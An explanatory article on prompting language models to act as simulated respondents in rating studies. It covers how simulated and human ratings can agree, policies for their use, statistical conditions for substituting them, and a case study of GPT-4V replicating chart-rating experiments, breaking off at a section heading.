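# Simulated respondents in rating studies: using language-model agents in place of, before or alongside human raters

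## What a rating study measures and what it means for a simulation to agree with people

A rating study measures people's impressions by asking them to score objects, such as charts, product ideas or a chatbot's replies, or to respond to statements on a fixed scale. Recruiting and paying raters is slow and expensive, so since about 2022 some researchers have instead prompted large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) for the ratings those people would have given. A simulation can be meant to match the average rating, the spread of opinion, a particular person's answer or just the study's conclusion. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so how good it is depends on which one it should match.

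### Rating studies with people

The most common answer format is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert. A respondent reads a statement, such as "this chart is easy to read", and picks one of five or seven options ordered from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Likert called a single statement an item and used "scale" only for the combined score over several items, but most people now use "Likert scale" for the format. Other studies offer a slider from 0 to 100.

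Researchers usually code the options as 1 to 5 and average them. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the wording doesn't guarantee that they are equal, and statisticians still disagree about the practice. It seems to do little harm. *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* compared simulated Likert answers with the continuous quantities behind them, and scales with five or more points had comparable statistical properties.

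An item mean is the average human answer to one question, or the average human rating of one object. The spread of answers matters too, because an item mean of 3 can come from people who all chose 3 or from people split evenly between 1 and 5.

In one experiment, Reimann and colleagues had 62 German students use a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how well the points in 30 scatterplots fitted a line drawn through them. The plots came in five levels of noise, with six random versions of each. Ratings fell as the noise rose. In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment with a language model.

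Every student saw every noise level, which makes this a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one condition, and the researchers compare groups. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) describes the trade-off. Some people rate everything high, and a within-subjects design removes such differences from the comparison, so it needs fewer people. But raters can get practised, start to notice what the study is about, or carry an impression over from one object to the next.

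Between-subjects ratings can be misleading to compare because people judge a thing against whatever it brings to mind, so two groups may use different standards. In 1999 Birnbaum asked one group how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group how large 221 is, and 9 got the higher rating. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, got the same result (6.10 against 4.51) and traced it to the answer scale, because more than half of the people rating 9 gave it a 9. On a slider without numbers, 221 got the higher rating. But on that same slider −2 was rated higher than 2, presumably because −2 brings negative numbers to mind as the comparison and 2 doesn't necessarily. Language models have a related problem. Shao and colleagues found that a model could give three charts identical ratings when it saw each in a separate session, and clearly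 different ratings when it saw all three together.

### What a simulated respondent is

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to give the rating a person would give. For the scatterplots, Shao and colleagues began the prompt with a role, "You are an average user." They then provided the images and the original experiment's instructions, and asked for a score from 0 to 100 with a reason for each plot, in a fixed format that a script could read. In another study, people did a task with a chart, such as estimating an average, and then rated their confidence. The researchers simulated this with two prompts. The first asked the model to describe how it would do the task and what would be difficult, without giving an answer. The second included that description and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, from the viewpoint of an average participant.

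Many studies replace the average user with a persona, a description of a particular person. In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024) told a model to act as a character, such as a man aged 18–25, and to rate a preference for battery electric vehicles from 0 to 100. Their program took the first number in the reply as the rating. The persona prompt in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) instead describes a survey participant and asks the model to predict how that person would answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Either way, running the prompt once for each of a few hundred personas produces a simulated sample.

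An AI judge serves a different purpose from a simulated respondent. It is a language model asked how good something is. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines it as a model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. The two are easy to confuse because both can return a rating such as 4 out of 5.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) includes two prompts that show the difference between asking a model to judge a sentence and asking it to simulate a person's response. Both use "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. One prompt asks the model to classify a sentence as garden path or normal, a question with a correct answer. The other says that a Ms. Olson was asked whether the sentence is grammatical, and the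 model fills in her reply. If many real readers wrongly call the sentence ungrammatical, a good simulation should have many of its simulated readers do the same, although that answer would be an error from a model acting as a judge.

Papers do not always label their methods according to this distinction. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), models play a user of a stated gender, race, age and education and rate an AI assistant's reply. Despite the title, these models are simulated respondents, because their ratings should match those that such a user would give.

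### Where the idea came from

The early work used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. *Language Models Can Generate Human-Like Self-Reports of Emotion* (2022) describes one of the first attempts with a rating scale, in which four variants of GPT-3 filled in PANAS, a standard questionnaire about emotions.

The best-known term, "silicon sample", comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* the next year. For each real participant in several large American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory (ideology, party, race, gender, income, age) and had GPT-3 continue it. The people who wrote most of the text on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so the backstories had to come from a representative survey. The model supplies P(V | B), the chance of a vote V given a backstory B, and the survey supplies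 P(B), how common each backstory is. The method works only as far as the model gets P(V | B) right. Argyle and colleagues called the underlying property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in the model mirror those in human groups. They added that algorithmic fidelity does not imply the model can simulate a specific individual.

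Aher and colleagues simulated experiments instead of surveys. Their simulated participants reproduced the established findings of three classic studies: the Ultimatum Game, garden path sentences and Milgram's obedience experiment. In a fourth study, which asked for estimates of obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, most of the participants simulated by newer models gave perfectly correct answers, unlike real crowds.

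In human-computer interaction, Hämäläinen, Tavast and Kunnari (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic HCI Research Data*, had GPT-3 play an interviewee describing a video game experienced as art. The accounts were believable, and the researchers recommended using such data to think up and pilot studies, but said findings should still be validated on real people. Believability is a weaker standard than it sounds, because an answer that somebody might well give may not be the one that most people, or the person being simulated, would give.

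Results since then have been uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between items. It also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence. Such results are hard to interpret partly because different papers use "agreement" to mean different things.

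### Four kinds of agreement

Any answer is the sum of the item mean and the person's deviation from it. If the item mean is 4 and Ana answers 5, her deviation is +1. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this split to distinguish three levels at which a simulation can match people.

A simulation agrees with people on item means when its average rating of each item matches the average human rating. That is enough for someone who wants to know how well a product idea scores overall.

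Agreement on the distribution also requires the simulated ratings to have the same spread and shape as the human ones. Anyone who wants to know what share of customers would give the idea a 1 needs this kind of agreement. Models can fail badly at it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that should have split its answers 70 to 30 between two options gave the same one in all 200 calls, even though it stated the correct split when prompted to describe the distribution.

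Agreement on individual answers requires each person's simulated answer to match that person's own. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers to an item among the participants would leave the item's mean and distribution unchanged but remove the link between answer and person.

Simulated and human ratings can also agree on conclusions, meaning that they support the same finding even if the exact scores differ. Shao and colleagues judged their simulations this way. In the scatterplot experiment, most human ratings lay between 45 and 90 and most of the model's between 70 and 85, but the model's ratings largely supported the main finding that noise lowers the perceived fit.

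An invented example shows how much these can differ. Ana, Ben and Carla answer item 1 with 5, 4 and 3, and item 2 with 1, 2 and 3, so the item means are 4 and 2. A program predicts 4 for everybody on item 1 and 2 for everybody on item 2. Its errors on the six answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.67. The 1-to-5 scale has a range of four points, so a study could report this as 83% accuracy. The pooled correlation, computed over all six pairs of prediction and answer, is 0.77. Both figures look respectable, although the program has no information about Ana, Ben or Carla.

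The table sets that program beside three other simulations of the same six answers.

| Simulation | Item 1 (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Item 2 (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Average error | Pooled correlation | Item 1 rated above item 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | – | – | Yes |
| Item mean for everybody | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Real answers, Ana's and Carla's swapped | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 0.20 | Yes |
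| Too high for everybody | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.50 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Right deviations, wrong item means | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | No, a tie |

The swapped answers have exactly the human distribution, but their average error is twice that of the program that gives the same answer for everyone. Spread assigned to the wrong people raises the error, so a simulation with no spread scores better. The ratings that are too high keep the correlation of 0.77, because shifting all the ratings upwards and compressing the scale do not change correlation. Such inflated ratings are common in practice. The last simulation is the only one that places all three people correctly relative to the item mean, but it does not reproduce the one conclusion the study sought.

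Predicting the item means gives a high pooled correlation because some questions get higher answers than others. Testing whether a simulation captures differences between people requires computing the correlation within each item, or subtracting the item means first. Few researchers have done so. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only item means, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement score over the answers, and predicting the same answer for everyone does well on that kind of score. None reported the item mean as a baseline. When Ahn and colleagues added that baseline, it beat the language model in all four of their datasets.

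In real data, too, matching a population can conflict with matching its members. Namikoshi and colleagues scored their simulated car buyers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the errors on individual answers. By changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, they could improve one score while worsening the other.

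A simulation can predict individuals' answers accurately and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a researcher who wants to know whether donations differ by political affiliation. If the model guesses slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other, the errors cancel on average, but the estimated gap between the parties is wrong. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression using those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

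A simulation should also reproduce findings of "no difference", which are easy to forget when counting successes. Hullman and colleagues describe the largest comparison of this sort, in which Cui and colleagues reran 156 published studies with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

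## Deciding what simulated ratings may be used for: the case for and against

If simulated ratings show a false difference between two designs, the error does little harm when the team goes on to test both with people, but it can do a lot of harm when the team simply builds the winner. People therefore often disagree about how to use simulated ratings, as well as about how accurate they are. Some would let them replace human ratings, others would use them only to screen ideas before recruiting anyone, others would combine them statistically with human ratings, and some would not use them at all.

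### Four policies

Some companies already sell simulated respondents as a replacement for human ones. A poll aggregator's post, FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), describes a booming market. Aaru pitches political research that uses AI agents instead of human respondents, and Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour. Researchers who favour replacement argue from past matches between models and people, and Hullman and colleagues give several examples. Brand and colleagues varied the price of a product and found that a GPT model's simulated demand fell as the price rose, as economic theory predicts. They took this as support for studying consumer preferences with simulations. Binz and colleagues trained a model on data from psychology experiments and say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment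 expressible in natural language". On this view, once a model has matched people on enough tasks, researchers have little reason to pay people to confirm its results on the next one.

Under a screening policy, researchers use simulated ratings only to decide what to test with people. A team with thirty chart designs could simulate ratings for all of them, then recruit people to rate the best five. Grossmann and colleagues, quoted by Hullman and colleagues, say that simulated participants could at least be useful for generating hypotheses. Because models tend to overstate effects, Sarstedt and colleagues advise using them to rank the options and ignoring the sizes of the differences.

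Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, argue for combining model predictions with human answers. They think treating predictions as answers trusts the model too much, and discarding them wastes information. A prediction that is always one point too high is still useful if it rises and falls with people's real answers, because researchers can measure the extra point with a human sample. They tested this approach on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. Conventional machine-learning predictions improved the estimates of averages about as much as 7–12% more respondents would have, and language models improved them by less.

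The benefit also varies by question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that captures how people differ on paying $4 more for an oat-milk latte but produces near-identical or misleading answers on whether to ban gas stoves. A firm with such a model should spend more of its budget for human respondents on the gas-stove question.

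Others reject simulated respondents altogether. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) call them a threat to the integrity of user-experience research, which studies how people use websites and apps. They object in particular to the industry's argument that the data only has to be good enough and that future tuning will solve the remaining problems. All three work at UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing designs with people, so they have a commercial interest, as Aaru does on the other side. Courtney Kennedy, vice president of methods and innovation at Pew Research Center, which has no such product to sell, takes a similar position. "We only interview real people," she says. In her view, polling is fundamentally about what humans are thinking and experiencing.

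The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) does not ban AI-generated responses, but its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, defines participants as human beings. Researchers who include AI-generated responses must identify them and describe how they generated them, and should not call such data a "poll" or a "survey". In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) ranked three uses by risk. Testing a questionnaire before launch is the safest. Filling in missing answers is riskier, especially for groups with few or no human answers, and replacing respondents is the riskiest.

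### The case for simulated ratings

The most obvious advantage of simulated raters is their lower cost, although the saving depends heavily on which human sample they are compared with. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people $1.25 for a five-minute online survey, or $15 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 raters would cost $1,250 before any fees. A more carefully recruited sample costs much more, because few people respond and pollsters have to contact many. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer.

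Simulations are cheaper, but not always by a factor of thousands. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that an experiment with 500 simulated respondents, three models, four kinds of persona and two tasks cost about $3,000 and took about 80 hours on one laptop. Running one respondent through one task cost roughly $0.15 to $0.40, depending on the model, and longer personas cost more. A short prompt without a long personal history would be far cheaper.

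Checking the model costs money too. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works through an invented budget with $8 per person and $0.002 per simulated response. An experiment with two groups of 1,000 people each costs $16,000. The alternative uses 500 people to measure the model's errors, then 3,246 simulated responses, and costs about $4,006. The people cost $4,000 of that, so a cheaper model could save only about $6. The example also assumes a very good model, with an estimated error of at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the smallest effect of interest is 0.05. If the error were as large as that effect, the design would fail with any number of simulated responses.

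Simulated respondents also don't get tired. Hullman and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Dillion and colleagues to use them for questionnaires too long for people. In a rating study, a model could rate a thousand charts, each in a fresh session, so that no impression carries over from one chart to the next, as it can in a within-subjects design. But the model would then not compare charts side by side, which can change its ratings.

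Simulation would save the most money with people who are hard to reach, such as elites and small minorities. For people researchers cannot reach at all, such as people in the past, it would provide data that nobody could otherwise collect. But simulated answers are also hardest to check for these groups. Rothschild and colleagues think simulated answers are likely to be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach. They also point out that ordinary online panels remain fairly cheap, which weakens the economic case for simulating people who are easy to recruit.

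A newer argument is that some online panels are already partly simulated, because their members use language models to answer. Xu and Malkin looked for this in July and August 2025 with a survey about privacy and drones. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a panel popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin could not confirm these suspected cases. The samples are also small, but the gap between the panels is far too large to be chance.

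Other estimates vary just as widely. In one survey that Xu and Malkin cite, 34% of participants said they had used a language model. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarises a study by Prolific's own researchers, who found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms. Prolific has an interest in a low number. The studies also measure different things, since a person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot has used a language model but has not had AI complete the whole survey.

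For rating studies, it matters whether these people also let the model choose their ratings. Xu and Malkin could not tell, but one result suggests that many did not. All the chatbots they tried answered a multiple-choice comprehension check correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected model users passed it, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, a bad panel adds more random ratings than model-generated ones.

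Either way, this is a better argument for choosing and checking a panel than for replacing it. If 8% of a panel's members use a language model, replacing them all with simulated respondents would raise that share to 100%. Simple measures may help. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. Suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were low-quality, with answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

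### The case against

Kuric and colleagues' central objection to simulated respondents is that a language model lacks genuine perception and memories and produces its output from patterns in existing text. It has never tried to read a chart on a small screen, for example, or given up on a confusing form. They cite Imschloss and colleagues, who found that models could describe images accurately and still fail to draw the inferences that people drew from them. The inferences that the models did share with people were mostly associations that are common in writing, such as lavender being calming.

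A model may be able to predict how people will rate an experience without having it, just as a pollster can forecast how farmers will vote without being a farmer. Its accuracy depends on whether the text it learned from contains enough information about the experience, which it may for familiar questions. Kuric and colleagues also cite Sanders and colleagues, whose simulated answers correlated strongly with real ones when earlier surveys suggested the answer, but failed to predict support for the war in Ukraine, which was a new issue. This limitation matters to product teams because they usually want ratings of something new.

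The training text also represents some people much better than others. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that simulations can be less accurate and less varied for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who appear less often or less faithfully online. In one study they describe, Wang and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular demographic groups. The answers were closer to what outsiders expect of a group than to what its members say. Rothschild and colleagues add that companies tune public models to avoid controversial positions, which makes the models particularly limited on emotionally charged topics. Such errors might not invalidate a study of the general public if the affected groups are small, but they would invalidate a study of what one of those groups thinks.

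The errors are easy to miss because the answers look right. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes a gap between "survey-shaped output and valid evidence". A spreadsheet of simulated ratings has the same columns as a human one, and the reasons given for the ratings are often sensible. A believable answer need not be a typical one, yet some researchers have treated human judges' inability to tell simulated text from real text as a sign of validity. Hullman and colleagues also warn against using a model's stated reasons to corroborate its ratings, since those reasons can leave out features of the prompt that systematically changed the answer. In the tests by Kuric and colleagues, personas and step-by-step reasoning made the output more believable but not meaningfully more accurate.

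Widespread use could also change which questions researchers ask. Models probably do better with written messages than with tone of voice or gesture, and better with tightly specified questions than with messy real situations. Hullman and colleagues worry that researchers will gradually come to study whatever is easy to simulate. This concern is harder to test than the others, but it applies even to a team that uses simulations only to generate ideas.

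### When human data enters the study

Hullman and colleagues separate three strategies that differ in when and how researchers use human data. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers compare a model with people on some tasks, then use the model alone on related ones. For example, a team might find that a model matches people's ratings of scatterplots and then let it rate bar charts without human raters. Researchers who replace human raters usually justify it this way. In *simulate-then-validate*, the model picks out promising designs or hypotheses, and people then test them. *Statistical calibration* combines human and simulated data in one estimate, using a human sample to correct the model's errors.

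Which strategy is acceptable depends on whether the research is exploratory or confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for ideas worth testing, while confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis and reports how certain the result is. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations without a statistical correction for many exploratory tasks, but not as confirmatory evidence. Calibration can supply confirmatory evidence if its assumptions hold. One of these is that the people in the human sample come from the same population as the people the model simulates.

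The weak point of validate-then-simulate is generalising from the tasks researchers have checked to other tasks. If a person can explain what a metaphor is, we expect them to recognise one. Language models sometimes pass one such test and fail the other, so a match with human ratings on scatterplots is weaker evidence about bar charts than it would be for a human rater. Researchers have seldom tested this generalisation. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions.

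Simulate-then-validate is safer because people make the final decision on every design that reaches them. But they don't see the designs the model rejects, so if it wrongly rejects a good one, nobody notices. A team can check for this by having people rate a few of the rejected designs as well.

Calibration protects against bias, but so far it has reduced the number of human participants needed by less than one might hope. Hullman and colleagues give the example of Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. A team that has recruited enough people to measure the model's errors well may also be able to answer its question with those people alone.

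### Two conditions for plain substitution

Plain substitution means replacing human ratings with simulated ones and running the usual analysis. In *Large Language Models*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) derived two conditions that make this valid. Their framework covers any use of a language model to measure something, including simulated participants.

One condition is that the study must not have leaked into the model's training data. If the training data include an experiment's published result, the model may reproduce it, and its success will overstate how well it can predict a new experiment. To measure how common such memorization is, Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to complete the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, given the first half of each. It reproduced 344 descriptions exactly. When they told it to ignore information from after the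 bill's date, it still reproduced 330, so an instruction in the prompt is not a reliable fix.

A researcher can avoid testing a model on materials it saw in training by using one whose published weights (the numbers it learned in training) are older than the materials. Materials that were never public, such as an unreleased product design, also work. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of accuracy even if the model has seen some of the materials. If a team has 500 charts and picks 50 at random for people to rate, the model's accuracy on those 50 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 500, but not on other charts.

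The other condition is that the model's errors must leave the estimated quantity unchanged. What this requires depends on the quantity. To estimate one item mean, the errors have to average zero. To estimate the difference between two designs, the average error has to be the same for both, so a model that rates everything 0.5 points too high would still get the difference right. For a regression, which estimates how ratings change with some variable, Ludwig and colleagues give a general formula:

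simulated coefficient = human coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variable

Errors that have nothing to do with the variable drop out, and errors that vary with it go straight into the result.

Suppose people would give designs A and B the same average rating, 3.5 out of 5. The model errs by +0.2 on A and −0.2 on B, so it gives them averages of 3.7 and 3.3. This creates a false difference of 0.4 between the designs, even though the model's average error is zero and an error of 0.2 seems small on a five-point scale.

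Collecting more simulated ratings makes a false difference between two designs look more convincing. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each design gets n of them, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is √(1/n + 1/n). With 50 ratings per design, that is 0.2, so a false difference of 0.4 is 2 standard errors from zero, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10,000 per design, the standard error is 0.014, so the same difference is about 28 standard errors from zero, and any standard test would give overwhelming evidence that it is real. The standard error measures only random variation between ratings. It doesn't include an error that the model makes every time, and averaging more ratings from the same model won't remove that error.

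A guarantee of general accuracy would not solve this. Even if a model's average for each design is never off by more than 0.2, the difference between two designs can be off by 0.4. Ludwig and colleagues prove more broadly that only a model that reproduces the human measurement exactly is safe for every possible analysis. A less accurate model can be enough for a particular study if its errors happen to balance, but finding out whether they do requires comparing the model with people. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who already knew this would not need the simulation.

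*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports the simulation mentioned earlier, in which 95% confidence intervals based on 90% accurate labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, half like a design, and a model gets 900 people right in each group. In the first group, all 100 errors turn a dislike into a like, and in the second they all turn a like into a dislike. The model is 90% accurate in both groups, but its ratings put the share who like the design at 60% in the first and 40% in the second. This is an extreme case, but Egami and colleagues note that substitution works only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, which they say is rarely true in practice.

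They also developed a correction that uses a smaller set of labels from human experts, and it depends on those labels being right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulated cases where the human labels were wrong. The 95% intervals from uncorrected model labels never contained the true value, and the standard correction also failed because it inherited the bias of the human labels. Panel members' use of language models is therefore a problem for the combining policy as well. If some of the "human" answers come from chatbots, the correction will pull the estimate towards the chatbots' answers.

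Without any human data, the choice of model and prompt can decide the result. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, with nine prompts each, and compared the labels with the company's later stock returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction with the model and prompt. Because rerunning a simulation costs very little, a researcher could keep trying prompts until one gave the desired answer. When a human sample is used to correct the labels, every combination of model and prompt estimates the same human result. In tests on congressional bills, as few as 125 human labels removed most of the bias. A rating study may need more, because people agree more about the topic of a bill than about whether they like a design.

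The table applies the same reasoning to common uses of simulated ratings.

| Use | Policy | Agreement with people it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find broken branching in a questionnaire before launch | Screen | None on the ratings; the simulated answers only have to reach the faulty question |
| Choose which of many designs people should rate | Screen | Rough agreement on conclusions: the designs people like best must make the shortlist |
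| Decide which of two designs people rate higher | Replace | Agreement on conclusions, including "no difference"; the average error must be the same for both designs |
| Report a product's average rating | Replace | Item means |
| Compare the average ratings of two groups of customers | Replace | Differences between the groups' item means; the average error must be the same for both groups |
| Report what share of people would give the lowest rating | Replace | Distribution |
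| Predict a particular person's missing answer | Replace | Individual answers, with smaller errors than the item mean would give |
| Make an estimate from a human sample more precise | Combine | Partial agreement on individual answers; a constant error does no harm |
| Publish a result as a "poll" or "survey" | Do not use | No agreement is enough under AAPOR's code, which reserves these words for data that comes mainly from people |

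## A full case: the experiments of Shao and colleagues on chart ratings

Shao and colleagues tested whether simulated ratings of charts lead to the same conclusions as human ratings. A team needs some evidence of this before it lets simulated ratings decide which of two designs to build. They repeated experiments from six published papers with a language model in place of the participants, and compared the results with 17 conclusions that the original researchers had drawn from human ratings. The simulated ratings fully supported four of the 17 conclusions. Outside experts had felt confident about predicting five of the 17, and those five included three of the four that the simulated ratings supported. The study's main claim, that simulated ratings tend to match human ones where experts can already predict the result, is based on this overlap.

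The study came out as a preprint in May 2025 and in *IEEE Computer Graphics and Applications* later that year. Its main model was GPT-4V, OpenAI's first version of GPT-4 to accept images. It was the strongest model that accepted images when the work began, but it is now several generations old. The researchers also tried three small open models, which were too poor at interpreting charts to be useful.

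### Study I: three ways to draw a time series

In 2016 Adnan and colleagues had 24 people use charts of values over time for four tasks: finding the highest value, finding the lowest, comparing the totals of two periods, and spotting a trend. People rated how easy each chart was to use and how confident they felt. The charts showed values by position (a line chart), colour (a heatmap) or area (an icicle plot). An icicle plot stacks blocks in tiers, so the block for a week sits above the smaller blocks for its days. People gave the icicle plot lower ratings on three of the tasks, but it did very well for comparing totals, where a viewer can compare the blocks for two weeks.

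Shao and colleagues left out the interactive and circular versions of the charts, which they thought the model could not handle. They obtained each rating in three stages. First, the model wrote notes on the three kinds of chart. Then it received those notes with the task and the images, and listed the steps for doing the task and the likely difficulties. Finally, it received that list with the rating criteria and gave its ratings. They ran this procedure 30 times for each task. They always put all three charts in one prompt, because ratings from separate sessions could come out identical.

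On three of the tasks the model rated the icicle plot lowest, as people had. It also rated the icicle plot lowest for comparing totals, where people had found it especially good. The model's list of steps showed the error: it planned to add up the blocks for single days and missed that the block for the week already shows the total. The researchers then replaced the model's own notes with one sentence telling it to look at the size of the parent block when adding up the blocks below. The model then planned sensible steps and gave the icicle plot its highest confidence rating.

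The repair suggests that one missing piece of knowledge can cause a poor rating. But the researchers knew something needed repairing because they had people's answers. A team with a new kind of chart would have no human results to compare with.

They also wrote 24 user profiles based on the original participants, varying in gender, age, occupation and education. The profiles barely changed the ratings. Raising the temperature made the answers more random, but the added variation did not resemble the differences between people. Shao and colleagues concluded that the model could at best stand in for an average user, and in the prompts for their next study they asked for one.

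### Study II: five more papers

For the second study, Shao and colleagues searched leading journals and conferences for experiments they could repeat closely. Roughly a hundred papers had materials on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research data. They excluded most of these because the papers were surveys, tested a newly invented chart, involved interaction or 3D, or did not evaluate charts, which left five. Their prompts used the original instructions, and they did not refine the prompts to get better results. This makes the test fairer than one with prompts adjusted until they worked, although refined prompts might have produced better results.

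Two weaknesses of GPT-4V forced changes to the experiments. Its ratings were comparable only within a session, so experiments in which each person had seen only one kind of chart became within-subjects designs. It also often failed when it received more than nine images, so it was given small batches where people had seen dozens of charts. Differences between the simulated and human ratings could therefore partly result from the changed procedure.

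**Fit estimation.** In the scatterplot experiment by Reimann and colleagues, people's ratings differed between every pair of noise levels, and fell faster at low noise than at high noise. The researchers had predicted this curve from Fechner's law, a rule in psychology that people notice a given change less as the starting level rises. GPT-4V rated six sets of five plots, five times each. Its ratings also fell as noise increased, but they hardly changed between the two lowest noise levels and then dropped sharply at the third. Someone using the model to compare two fairly clean plots would have seen almost no difference, even though people were most sensitive to noise in that range.

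In a second experiment, Reimann and colleagues also shifted the points off-centre, so that more of them lay on one side of the line. People rated these plots lower, but the effect was surprisingly small. The strongest shift lowered ratings by 8.5 points out of 100, while going from the lowest noise to the highest reduced them by 36.3. Noise also affected the simulated ratings much more than the shift did. A strong shift lowered them, but they didn't fall steadily as the shift grew.

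The model's agreement with people that the shift matters less than noise is less impressive than it looks, because a rater that could barely detect the shift would produce the same result. Shao and colleagues observed that the model was less sensitive to off-centre points than people were.

**Missing data.** Sarma and colleagues studied scatterplots in which some values were missing. One version left the missing points out. Another filled them in with estimates, drawn as hollow points, and others also showed how uncertain the estimates were, for example with bars or colour gradients. People estimated an average or a trend, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-4V five of the six versions together, in 40 sessions per task, and left out the sixth, which was animated.

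For estimating an average, people were most confident when the chart left the missing points out. The chance of a rating of 3 or higher was then 64%, against 52% with plain estimates and less when the chart showed uncertainty. In the simulated ratings, plain estimates came first, with 57% at 3 or higher. Leaving the points out gave 48%, slightly below the 50% for colour gradients. Sarma and colleagues had made the same mistake before their experiment, when they expected people to be aware of the missing information and feel less confident. For estimating a trend, people's confidence did not differ significantly between the versions, but the simulated ratings showed clear differences.

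In one of the other three papers, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues asked people which of four timeline shapes was easiest to read. Most people chose a horizontal line. The model chose it in 97% of its answers and a vertical line in the rest. It never chose a circle or spiral, though some people did.

He et al. had people rate black-and-white textures for bar charts, pie charts and maps. GPT-4V did not fully match any of the experiment's four conclusions. It also gave nearly the same score for all five words on the visual appeal scale (enjoyable, likable, pleasing, nice and appealing), while people's scores varied more.

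Bradley and colleagues changed the limits of a chart's vertical axis so that the same values appeared near the top or the bottom. People judged the values to be larger when they were near the top. The simulated ratings showed the opposite effect, and Shao and colleagues think the model was relying mainly on the numbers printed along the axis. Their appendix describes the direction of the effect inconsistently, but their summary counts the result as a failure. The procedure may also have contributed, because Bradley and colleagues kept the two versions far apart so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose, while Shao and colleagues showed GPT-4V both versions side by side.

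### How confident the experts were

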